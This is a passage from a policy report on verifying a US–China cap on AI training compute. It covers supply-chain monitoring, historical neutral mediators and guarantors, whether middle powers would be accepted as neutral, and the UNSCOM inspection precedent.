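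Records of the fastest memory are a good guide to AI chip production because a large share of that memory goes into AI chips. A factory's lithography machines limit how many chips it can print, and their maintenance records could show how heavily the factory has used them. Records of wafers and chemicals are less useful because factories also use these materials to make chips for phones and cars.

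Andersson Sundén and colleagues include semiconductor export data in the continuous monitoring they propose for an AI treaty. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could collect much of this data without entering an American or Chinese data centre. Suppliers would have to reveal sales they normally keep confidential. Governments could limit the harm from disclosure by having each company report to a trusted office that published only totals and unexplained gaps.

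The records would cover American chips much better than Chinese ones. Export controls have kept the most advanced Dutch machines out of China and restricted its purchases of fast memory, so Chinese companies have had to use older machines, stockpiles and domestic suppliers. Dutch records of the older machines would still help. But as China makes more for itself, outsiders can learn less from their own sales, so verifiers would also need access to Chinese suppliers' records. Washington would probably insist on this access before letting a coalition publish a detailed account of American chip production.

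Supplier countries could also threaten to withhold machines or memory from a power that expelled inspectors. Leicht suggests a version of this to protect his frontier project. If Washington stopped selling chips to the project, the coalition would restrict supplies that American chipmakers need. He expects Nvidia to lobby against a cut-off that would hurt its business. He also calls the plan a highly risky bet, because it would use up some of these countries' best leverage.

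US export rules apply to some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, so the Dutch government does not fully control the leverage that Dutch machines provide. Brookings warns that the United States might also restrict chip sales or use its security relationships to discourage countries from joining a coalition. It advises middle powers not to treat their place in the supply chain as leverage at all.

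Japan, South Korea and the European Union have also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that said members could not also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The department declined to comment, and it is unclear whether it sent the letter. Washington might not consider a body duplicative if it only collected sales records, but almost certainly would if it threatened to cut off American chipmakers.

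Withholding supplies would also give the coalition less leverage over China than over the United States. It could seriously harm American chipmakers, but Chinese ones already manage without the best equipment. With China, the coalition would gain more by offering to resume sales in return for compliance. Washington would probably oppose that offer, and the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments would find it hard to make without American consent.

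## What neutral hosts and mediators have achieved

Countries with little power have hosted much stronger rivals and mediated between them for decades. Some only provided a building, and one held billions of dollars until both sides had done what they promised. Most of this work consists of four services, which the table applies to the cap of 10²⁶ operations.

| Service | Example under the cap | What both rivals would have to trust |
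|---|---|---|
| Offering a venue | Housing the negotiators for several months | The host's discretion and security |
| Carrying messages | Passing on a private offer to stop one training run if the other side stops one too | The messenger's accuracy |
| Proposing terms | Drafting a rule on whether further training of a finished model counts | The drafter's competence and fairness |
| Guaranteeing the result | Holding a deposit that a government loses if it breaks the cap | The guarantor's judgement, and its willingness to act against either power |

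### Helsinki and Vienna as hosts

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which led to the first limits on American and Soviet long-range nuclear missiles, opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. The United States had preferred Vienna, partly because Finland had a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union, so the two sides agreed to alternate between the cities. They held seven sessions over two and a half years.

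Finland and Austria provided security, premises and quiet, but had no say in the terms. The two delegations often met in each other's embassies. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, struck the most important bargain of 1971 secretly in Washington with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, while most of the American delegation knew nothing about it. Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the agreements in Moscow in May 1972, and each country relied on its own satellites to check the other's compliance.

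The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a quarrel about where to meet because they had two acceptable cities to choose from, but SALT would probably have succeeded without Helsinki.

From 1955 to 1970, when the United States and China had no diplomatic relations, their ambassadors met 136 times in third countries, first in Geneva and then in Warsaw. Their only formal agreement, reached in the first few weeks, let civilians stranded in either country go home.

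### Switzerland and Pakistan as messengers

The United States broke off relations with Iran in April 1980, during the hostage crisis, and Switzerland began representing American interests in Tehran. Swiss diplomats helped American citizens there and passed messages between the two governments.

In January 2020, after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Washington used an encrypted fax machine at the Swiss embassy to urge Iran not to escalate. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Swiss ambassador, Markus Leitner, then carried messages between them for several days. Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops but killed nobody, and both sides stopped there. The Swiss channel let them explain themselves in private, though each already had good reasons to avoid a war.

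In 2003 Leitner's predecessor, Tim Guldimann, forwarded a plan for a broad settlement that he said had support at the top of the Iranian government. American officials could not tell how much of it came from Tehran and how much from Guldimann, and that kind of doubt can make a mediator's message useless. The Bush administration did not pursue the plan.

Pakistan provided the same service between Washington and Beijing. It was an American ally on good terms with China, and in 1970 Nixon asked its president, Yahya Khan, to tell the Chinese leaders that he wanted to open talks. Pakistani diplomats carried the replies, and in July 1971 Kissinger flew secretly from Pakistan to Beijing. American and Chinese officials then set up a direct channel in Paris and no longer needed Pakistan as a messenger, which often happens when a go-between succeeds.

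### Norway's secret channel

In January 1993 two Israeli academics met officials of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) at a country house in Sarpsborg, Norway. Terje Rød-Larsen, who ran the Norwegian research institute Fafo, had arranged the meeting with help from Norway's foreign ministry. Israel could deny involvement because it had not yet sent an official.

At first the Norwegians mostly stayed out of the negotiating room. They booked the houses, paid the bills and telephoned both sides between meetings. Israeli officials joined in May, and the Norwegian role grew as the talks became harder. One night in August, Norway's foreign minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, met his Israeli counterpart, Shimon Peres, in Stockholm and settled the last disputed wording over hours of telephone calls to the PLO's headquarters in Tunis. The two sides initialled the agreement in Oslo a few days later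 and signed it in Washington in September.

The Israelis and Palestinians wrote most of the text of the Oslo Accords. Norway gave them secrecy and time and, late in the process, some help with the terms. It could not make either side carry out those terms, and the two sides never reached the final settlement that was supposed to follow.

Norway was also closer to Israel than to the PLO. The historian Hilde Henriksen Waage, in *Norway's Role in the Middle East Peace Talks* (2005), argues that a weak mediator could keep its role only by working largely on the stronger side's terms. A middle power mediating between Washington and Beijing would face similar pressure, except that both rivals are far stronger than the mediator.

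### Algeria as drafter and guarantor

Algeria did more than any of the other countries. By late 1980 Iran had held 52 Americans hostage for a year, and its government refused to negotiate directly with the United States. Algerian diplomats travelled between the two capitals, explained each side's legal and political limits to the other, and found a form of agreement both could accept. Iran and the United States each made their promises to Algeria instead of signing a treaty with each other, and Algeria published the promises as a declaration on 19 January 1981.

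Neither side wanted to go first. Iran feared that the United States would keep its frozen money once the hostages were free, and Washington feared that Iran would take the money and keep the hostages. The solution was an escrow, in which an outsider holds something valuable until an agreed condition is met:

1. The United States moved almost $8 billion of Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank.
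2. The hostages left Tehran on Algerian aircraft.
3. Algeria certified that all 52 had left Iran.
4. The bank released the money. About $2.9 billion went to Iran, and the rest paid or secured Iranian debts.

This made Algeria a verifier as well as a broker, but anyone could check the fact it verified by counting passengers. Certifying that no Chinese or American developer had exceeded 10²⁶ operations would take far more judgement.

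The settlement also created a tribunal in The Hague for the two countries' financial claims. Each government appoints three of its nine judges, and the other three come from third countries. The tribunal has ordered Iran to pay American claimants more than $2 billion. Its mix of judges is a useful precedent for adding neutral members to a commission on disputed AI evidence, although the tribunal decides claims about money and contracts, and Iran had set aside $1 billion in advance to pay the awards.

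Washington and Tehran still made the main decisions. Iran's parliament had set the conditions for releasing the hostages, and the Americans decided how much money they would return. Iran badly needed the money because it was at war with Iraq, and both Washington and Tehran wanted to finish the negotiations before Ronald Reagan took office on 20 January.

Algeria was not especially neutral either. It was a revolutionary state that Iran's new leaders trusted, and it represented Iranian interests in Washington.

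### Does a mediator have to be neutral?

Many scholars think that closeness to one side can help a mediator. The political scientist Saadia Touval argued in *Biased Intermediaries* (1975) that a mediator with strong ties to one party can persuade or press it to make concessions, and that the other party will accept a biased mediator for that reason. Egypt accepted American mediation with Israel in the 1970s because only Washington had much chance of getting Israel to leave the Sinai.

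Andrew Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) gives a different, informational reason. Suppose Washington wants a cap of 10²⁶ operations and Beijing wants a higher one. Washington would accept the higher cap if it knew Beijing would otherwise walk out, but Beijing might be bluffing. A mediator who cares only about getting a deal has a reason to say Beijing is serious whether or not it is, so Washington learns nothing. A mediator who also wants the lower cap would advise accepting the higher one only if necessary, so Washington can believe that advice.

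But Kydd reached nearly the opposite result in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006) for a different problem, whether each side believes the other will cooperate. There, an unbiased mediator does better. The earlier scores for the cap show why, since keeping it is worthwhile only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to comply. Suppose Beijing thinks Washington is 50% likely to comply, and a mediator who always vouches for Washington when it is honest now vouches for it.

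- If the mediator would also vouch for a dishonest Washington 20% of the time, by mistake, Beijing's estimate rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. It keeps the cap.
- If the mediator favours Washington and would cover for it 80% of the time, the estimate rises only to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.4), or 56%. Beijing breaks the cap.

A broker who helps settle the terms of a US–China limit on AI may be more effective if it is close to one side, but anyone who vouches for compliance needs to be neutral. Britain, for example, might advise Washington well on what Beijing will accept but struggle to reassure Beijing about what American companies are doing.

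The statistical evidence on whether neutral mediators do better than biased ones is mixed. Isak Svensson's *Who Brings Which Peace?* (2009), a study of peace agreements in civil wars between 1989 and 2004, found that biased mediators were more likely to produce agreements with detailed provisions, such as power-sharing, while neutral ones tended to hurry toward any deal that would stop the fighting. Bernd Beber's *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* (2012) found that unbiased mediators did better after accounting for the different conflicts that each kind of mediator takes on. Neither result applies easily to two nuclear powers that are not fighting each other.

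Touval's argument also depends on the mediator having some leverage over its friend, as Washington had over Israel through American aid. A middle power close to Washington or Beijing could offer advice that its friend believed, but could not promise to deliver concessions from that friend.

### Why Russia rejected Switzerland

Norway was a NATO member when it worked on the Oslo channel. Switzerland has been formally neutral for two centuries, but on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, it adopted the European Union's sanctions. That August, Switzerland offered to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow. Russia refused, and a foreign ministry spokesman said Switzerland had lost its neutral status and could not act as an intermediary.

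So legal neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient. What a country does in the dispute at hand seems to matter more, as Turkey's experience in 2022 suggests. Turkey belongs to NATO and had sold armed drones to Ukraine, but it had not joined the sanctions on Russia, and it controls the straits out of the Black Sea. In July 2022, Turkey and the United Nations brokered an agreement that let Ukraine export grain by sea. Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN inspectors checked the ships together until Russia withdrew a year later.

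A mediator's alliances can still matter. NATO was not a party to the conflict between Israel and the PLO, but in talks on AI, Norway's most important ally, the United States, would be one of the two rivals. Those talks would test Norway's neutrality much more than Oslo did.

The Swiss case is also a single refusal, by a government at war that had strong reason to punish countries for imposing sanctions. Even then, Russia kept Switzerland as its representative in Georgia. China had no comparable complaint, and sent officials to Geneva to meet Americans in 2024 and again in May 2025, when the two governments agreed to cut tariffs. Later trade talks that year took place in London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. Britain, Sweden and Spain are all in NATO, so Beijing evidently does not insist on a neutral host. It might object more if Switzerland supported American chip controls.

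### The 2024 talks in Geneva

Switzerland provided only the venue for the first official US–China talks on AI, on 14 May 2024. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks when they met in California the previous November.

The two governments sent different kinds of teams. Two technology officials, Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, led the American delegation, which came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department (Watson 2024, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*). The Chinese delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator, but its co-chair, Yang Tao, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, took this difference as a sign that Beijing saw the meeting as a matter of bilateral relations first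 and AI safety second.

The United States and China also wanted different things from their first AI dialogue. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese protested against American "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, 2024). Both sides were polite about the discussion afterwards, but it produced no decisions and no joint statement (China-US Focus, *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue*, 2024). The next official round was not held until September 2026.

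The gap of more than two years probably had several causes. China wanted relief from export controls, which Washington would not discuss as a safety matter. The US election then replaced the administration that had arranged the talks. Within a week of the meeting, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned that AI talks could not be fully separated from the rest of the US–China relationship and that outside events might derail them.

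A better host could not have solved any of these problems. Biden and Xi reached the most notable agreement of that period themselves, affirming in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Unofficial talks and Singapore's conference

Unofficial contacts, known as Track 2 dialogues, have been steadier. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that while the diplomats were in Geneva, American and Chinese experts with close government ties were holding a longer and more detailed exchange in Thailand, one of a series. R. David Edelman, who had spent seven years in a similar dialogue, told a Brookings podcast in 2026 that both countries were anxious about AI's effect on national security. He and his host also discussed common worries about cyberattacks and biological threats.

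Singapore has organised something similar for scientists. In April 2025, when many of them were already in the city for a large machine-learning conference, its government convened more than 100 participants from 11 countries to discuss AI safety research. They included staff of the leading American AI companies and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which sorts the open problems into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them after release.

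Singapore provided a venue and some help with drafting. The participants, who did not speak for their governments, supplied the content. They agreed on a list of research problems, which is much easier than agreeing on a cap because nobody has to give anything up. Still, rules on what counts toward a cap would need this kind of technical groundwork, and engineers who have already argued over definitions in Singapore would save the diplomats some time.

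Singapore also hosted the 2018 summit between Trump and Kim Jong Un and spent about S$16 million on it. The meeting went smoothly, but the negotiations that followed on North Korea's nuclear weapons collapsed within a year.

### What the Geneva summit is for

The next large AI gathering in a neutral country is the Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, the fifth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives it the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the priorities of spreading prosperity through AI and encouraging its safe and responsible use. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the CERN physics laboratory until 2025, is leading the preparations.

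The main event of Switzerland's AI summit will cost around 6 million Swiss francs, roughly half of what Singapore spent on hosting the Trump–Kim summit. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, has said the event will succeed despite a rather small budget.

Neither that announcement nor the official description in BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) mentions a US–China track, a limit on AI or verification. The summit brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society, so it is poorly suited to private bargaining between two governments. American and Chinese officials could still meet on the sidelines, and a series of preparatory events is open to proposals. Tom Milton hopes verification will be a central topic, but that would require a sideline meeting,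 a preparatory event on the subject or a change of plan by the Swiss government.

Swiss members of parliament from every parliamentary group have called for the AI summit to focus on global AI risks (Schurter, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, 2026). The government opposed a motion on international rules for severe AI risks, though it partly shared the motion's aim (Inside IT, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026). It has recommended accepting another motion, which asks for more ambition and money.

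One of the second motion's backers, the Green politician Gerhard Andrey, argues that Switzerland has the trustworthiness that both the United States and China lack (Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*). His proposals would make Switzerland both a verifier and a broker. He wants its national cybersecurity testing institute to become an independent examiner of AI whose findings count internationally, and Geneva to become the place for governments to negotiate rules for the most dangerous systems. Andrey doesn't say why the United States or China would submit its models, and Switzerland has much less testing experience than Britain.

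*The Essential Convergence*, a report that the Strategic Foresight Group launched in Geneva in July 2026, already offers a rough draft of terms. It proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, which would set minimum safeguards against AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction and AI that permanently escapes human control. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China*, the report finds that governments, including the US and China, are increasingly adopting complementary safeguards such as testing before release and incident reporting.

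Thomas Greminger, head of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, supports the compact. He argues in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get even Washington and Beijing to negotiate (Greminger 2026). He may be right, but similar domestic rules fall far short of a mutual commitment, and the compact as described has no way to verify one. China has shown at least polite interest. According to ICT4Peace's *Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks*, China's internet regulator and a state-linked research institute invited Daniel Stauffacher, founder of the ICT4Peace foundation, to speak in Wuzhen in November about extreme AI risks and the road to Geneva.

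### Do Washington and Beijing need a broker?

Washington and Beijing already talk regularly, and in September they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). With embassies, telephone lines and a standing dialogue, they have little need for a country such as Switzerland to pass messages between them, and they can arrange their own meeting places. The objection that they need no broker is therefore mostly correct for venues and messages.

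Direct contact has failed before when relations were bad. China suspended several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The following February, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A quarrel over tariffs could similarly disrupt the AI dialogue, which is tied to the trade talks. An intermediary can't do much when one side has a direct channel and chooses not to use it, as China did in these cases, although unofficial meetings in Thailand or Singapore might keep the technical work going until the politicians resume.

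The case for a broker who proposes terms is stronger. In an opinion piece for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. The two governments would then move from exchanging views to writing rules, and each would search the other's draft for hidden advantages.

The psychologist Lee Ross described a 1986 survey that measured suspicion of a rival's proposals. Researchers asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to Ronald Reagan, 90% thought it was even-handed or good for the United States. The figure was 80% when they attributed it to a group of unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to Mikhail Gorbachev. Professional negotiators presumably read proposals more carefully than pedestrians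 do, but they need support from politicians and voters who may not. A draft from Singapore or Geneva could give both governments something to amend without appearing to accept the rival's idea.

Direct talks also can't supply a guarantor, because neither rival would let the other hold its deposit. Even with a neutral host, it is hard to find a deposit valuable enough to deter cheating. Iran wanted its money back badly enough to free the hostages, but a government that expected to win the AI race by cheating would willingly forfeit $8 billion. The AI infrastructure that MIRI's commentary suggests moving to third countries would be a more serious stake. But the host would have to be prepared to act against it, probably during a crisis, which Algeria never had to do.

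## Whether Washington and Beijing would accept these countries as neutral

On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States signed an accord with nine partners on protecting AI supply chains and released a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries. Both steps make it harder for many of the countries likely to offer themselves as inspectors or brokers to achieve *perceived neutrality*, which a country has when each rival believes it will not favour the other, whatever its legal status.

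### Pax Silica and the November accord

The accord comes from Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. Seven countries founded the group in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. The EU joined in June, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the aim as a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China.

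Membership in Pax Silica doesn't commit a country to much. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean mentions complaints that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

The new accord, the San Francisco Declaration, is more pointed. The United States signed it with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The signatories promise to protect sensitive technologies, including knowledge, from theft or acquisition by hostile actors. They call for stronger enforcement of national rules and describe themselves as "aligned partners", according to the State Department's account carried in *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026). They plan five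 working groups but no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

A government that has just signed a text calling itself the aligned partner of one rival has a credibility problem if it volunteers to judge between the two. None of this means that a Singaporean engineer would falsify a report.

### Ten candidates compared

The table covers ten countries that could plausibly serve as verifiers, hosts or brokers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) analyzes India's entry into Pax Silica. *Norway Becomes 15th 'Pax Silica' Member* (2026), the source for Norway's entry, is from Doolpa, a less established outlet.

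| | Military alliance | Intelligence ties with the US | Part in US chip controls | Pax Silica | Working AI ties with China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | NATO, AUKUS | Five Eyes | Has some similar controls | Founder; signed accord | Tests Chinese open-weight models |
| Canada | NATO | Five Eyes | Has some similar controls | Outside in mid-2026 | Contacts between scientists |
| Japan | US treaty ally | Close | Restricts chipmaking equipment | Founder; signed accord | Few |
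| South Korea | US treaty ally | Close | Its chipmakers need US permissions | Founder; signed accord | Mostly chip sales and factories |
| Netherlands | NATO | Close | Restricts ASML's sales | Through the EU | Mostly older chip machines |
| Norway | NATO | Close | No major part | Joined May 2026 | Few |
| Switzerland | None | Some cooperation | No major part | Unclear | Hosted the 2024 talks |
| Singapore | None, but hosts US forces | Close | Needs US licences to buy chips | Founder; signed accord | Regular digital policy talks |
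| India | None, but in the Quad | Shares satellite data | No major part | Member; signed accord | Few |
| UAE | None, but hosts US forces | Close | Needs US licences to buy chips | Signed accord | Reduced under US pressure |

Britain has the most experience of testing frontier models and is tied to Washington in nearly every column of the table. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea know most about the chip supply chain, and the Netherlands and Japan use their position in it to restrict sales to China. Four of the ten countries have no military alliance with the United States, but three of them signed the November accord. The fourth, Switzerland, has little experience of testing frontier models.

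The countries with skilled testers tend to be ones Washington trusts, because testers build their skills on unreleased American models, which go to those countries. Singapore is the main partial exception, since it has experience with AI audits and talks regularly to both Washington and Beijing.

Switzerland's record of neutrality is also weaker than the table suggests, even apart from its sanctions on Russia. For decades a Swiss company, Crypto AG, sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, many of which bought Swiss because they wanted a neutral supplier. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged the machines so that they could read the messages. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993. China would therefore have good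 reason to take apart and inspect any verification device supplied by Switzerland.

### How alignment reaches the inspector

The most obvious problem is that a US ally might share what its inspectors learn with Washington. Ottawa could forbid a Canadian inspector to pass on anything from a Chinese data centre, but Beijing could not check that the ban was obeyed, and Canada already shares sensitive reports with Washington through Five Eyes. Allies do sometimes hold back, and in October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services said they had become more careful about what they shared with the United States. But China would still be relying on a choice the Dutch could reverse without telling anyone.

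Dependence on American technology is a less visible influence on middle powers. Leicht points out in AI Frontiers that they control neither computing power nor the leading models, so their access depends on the great powers' trade and foreign policies.

The UAE gave up Chinese ties to secure its access to American technology. Its leading AI company, G42, removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies to reassure Washington, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The UAE benefited greatly, but it would now find it harder to present itself to Beijing as independent. In June 2026, Washington barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, which showed other buyers that they could lose access to American technology.

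Legal duties are harder to get around than either of these, because even a well-meaning government has to obey them. The November chip rule is an example.

### The November rule on remote access to chips

American controls had long restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using third countries to get round the restrictions. The National Security Council wrote the rule with the US Treasury, the department most closely associated with the AI talks. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

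The interim final rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold.

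A neutral verifier might need more chips than that. In the earlier example, it took 1,000 H100s to recheck, within a month, 1% of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. That is about a third over the threshold. If a facility in Singapore repeated calculations from Chinese companies' records, American officials could argue that it was providing computing power for those companies. The rule also covers chips that change use after delivery, so an existing Singaporean supercomputer could need a licence if it took on the work. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

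The rule probably wasn't written with verification in mind, and the two governments could agree to exempt verification from it. Without a firm exemption, a host would need Washington's permission to check China, and Beijing could reasonably question whether the host controlled the machine.

The rule would also make it harder for Singapore's government to build a neutral data centre than for an American company to build its own there. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because they might be diverted to China. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in those countries without a licence if the supplier reports the sale.

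The rule removes the Biden administration's January 2025 control on exporting the weights of advanced AI models. That would make it somewhat easier for an American developer to send a model to a foreign facility for testing.

### Chinese views of blocs and inspectors

Chinese policy is against groups like Pax Silica. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in 2023, opposes forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development and using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. No Chinese official appears to have said publicly whether a middle power could verify a limit on AI, so the best guide is what China has said and done about inspections elsewhere.

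The negotiations on a nuclear test ban in the mid-1990s are especially useful here because China participated. The United States wanted to use its own satellites and intelligence to call for an inspection, and China objected. Zou Yunhua, a Chinese military researcher who took part in the talks, explained in *China and the CTBT Negotiations* (1998) that only a few countries have such advanced means and could use them selectively against others. The final treaty lets members use evidence from satellites and sensors, but an inspection needs 30 votes from the 51-member executive council.

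Chinese scholars have also defended secrecy as protection for the weaker side. In *China and Nuclear Transparency* (2003), the Tsinghua University arms control expert Li Bin argued that uncertainty about the number and location of China's weapons protects its small arsenal, since an attacker can't be sure of destroying all of it. A full list of Chinese data centres would raise a similar worry, because Washington would learn how much computing power China has and where to strike it.

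China has accepted hundreds of visits from the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, many of them to ordinary commercial plants, so it doesn't reject inspectors on principle. Chinese researchers also helped write the November 2026 paper on verification tools that both countries would trust. This suggests that Beijing could accept an outside team with fixed rules and a definite list of sites, but would resist one that acted on American tips. Excluding those tips would seriously limit inspectors, because finding undeclared data centres depends heavily on intelligence.

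### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also set up its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The agreement calls it an independent intergovernmental organisation for cooperation and global governance, based in Shanghai. Xi told a conference that it was an answer to the Global South, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the same conference that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

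The founders of the global AI cooperation body include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries (AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026)). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Brunei, signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). In November, China became the first of the 38 founding members to approve the agreement (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)).

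The organisation is a poor candidate for inspector. Washington would be unlikely to see it as neutral, because China proposed and hosts it and its members include Russia and Iran. According to EconoTimes, it also focuses on practical partnerships and helping poorer countries build up their skills, which is different work from inspection. Beijing would have similar grounds to doubt the neutrality of the International AI Agency that Haydn Belfield proposed, which would be made up of American allies.

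The organisation's members may be more useful than the organisation itself. According to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026), Brazil sent a minister, Esther Dweck, to the signing. Indonesia and Kazakhstan also sent ministers. These countries have working relations with both powers and could supply inspectors whom Beijing would find hard to dismiss as American proxies.

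### Would Washington accept an inspector Beijing trusts?

Most discussion of neutrality is about whether China would trust America's friends. Washington would also have to decide whether to trust China's friends, and the November rule suggests it might not. Brazil and Indonesia signed China's agreement in July, and four months later American officials named both as places where chips might leak to China. The officials were concerned about smuggling, not the honesty of the two countries' engineers, but an official who worries about one will probably worry about the other.

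The United States has accepted intrusive outside inspection before. OPCW inspectors watched it destroy its chemical weapons, a job it finished in July 2023, but it no longer wanted those weapons. In 1998, Congress passed a law to carry out the chemical weapons treaty that let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and the Senate insisted that no samples leave the country for analysis. An AI agreement with the same two conditions would let Washington close a data centre to inspectors and keep evidence from leaving the country. If China had the same rights, the inspectors might never see anything important.

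In 2002 Washington also led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian who ran the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. American officials accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said they objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have meant inspections there while the Bush administration was preparing for war. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with China voting against. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

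An inquiry that Beijing can accept may not satisfy Washington. In the study of Covid-19's origins in Wuhan in early 2021, who controlled the data mattered more than who wrote the report. Seventeen experts from abroad and 17 from China carried out the study for the World Health Organization (WHO), and their joint report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The United States and 13 other governments complained that the experts had lacked access to complete original data. The WHO's head said the laboratory theory needed more investigation, and that July China rejected his plan for a second phase.

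### How American intelligence used UNSCOM

The clearest case of a compromised inspectorate is the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It had no inspectors of its own, so governments lent it experts and kept paying them. It also had no satellites or spies, so it couldn't have found what Iraq was hiding without help from national intelligence services, above all the American one. An American U-2 spy plane took photographs for it.

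From 1996 some UNSCOM inspectors carried radio scanners to record Iraqi security forces as they moved documents and equipment ahead of a visit. UNSCOM's leaders knew about this and regarded it as part of the job. They did not know that American intelligence had hidden equipment in UNSCOM's network of cameras and relay stations, which sent pictures from Iraqi sites to Baghdad. As the Washington Post's Barton Gellman reported in March 1999, the equipment was there to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications that had nothing to do with banned weapons.

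UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors from Iraq in December 1998, hours before American and British bombing began, and never went back. For years Iraq had called UNSCOM a front for American spying, often as an excuse, and the accusation now turned out to be partly true.

UNSCOM's main weakness was that it depended on one government for equipment and experts it could not check, rather than the nationality of its chairmen, who came first from neutral Sweden and then from Western-aligned Australia. An AI verifier would also be tempted to depend on one government, particularly for help finding undeclared data centres. A network device that records every message between chips would be a far better place to hide a listening tool than a camera relay.

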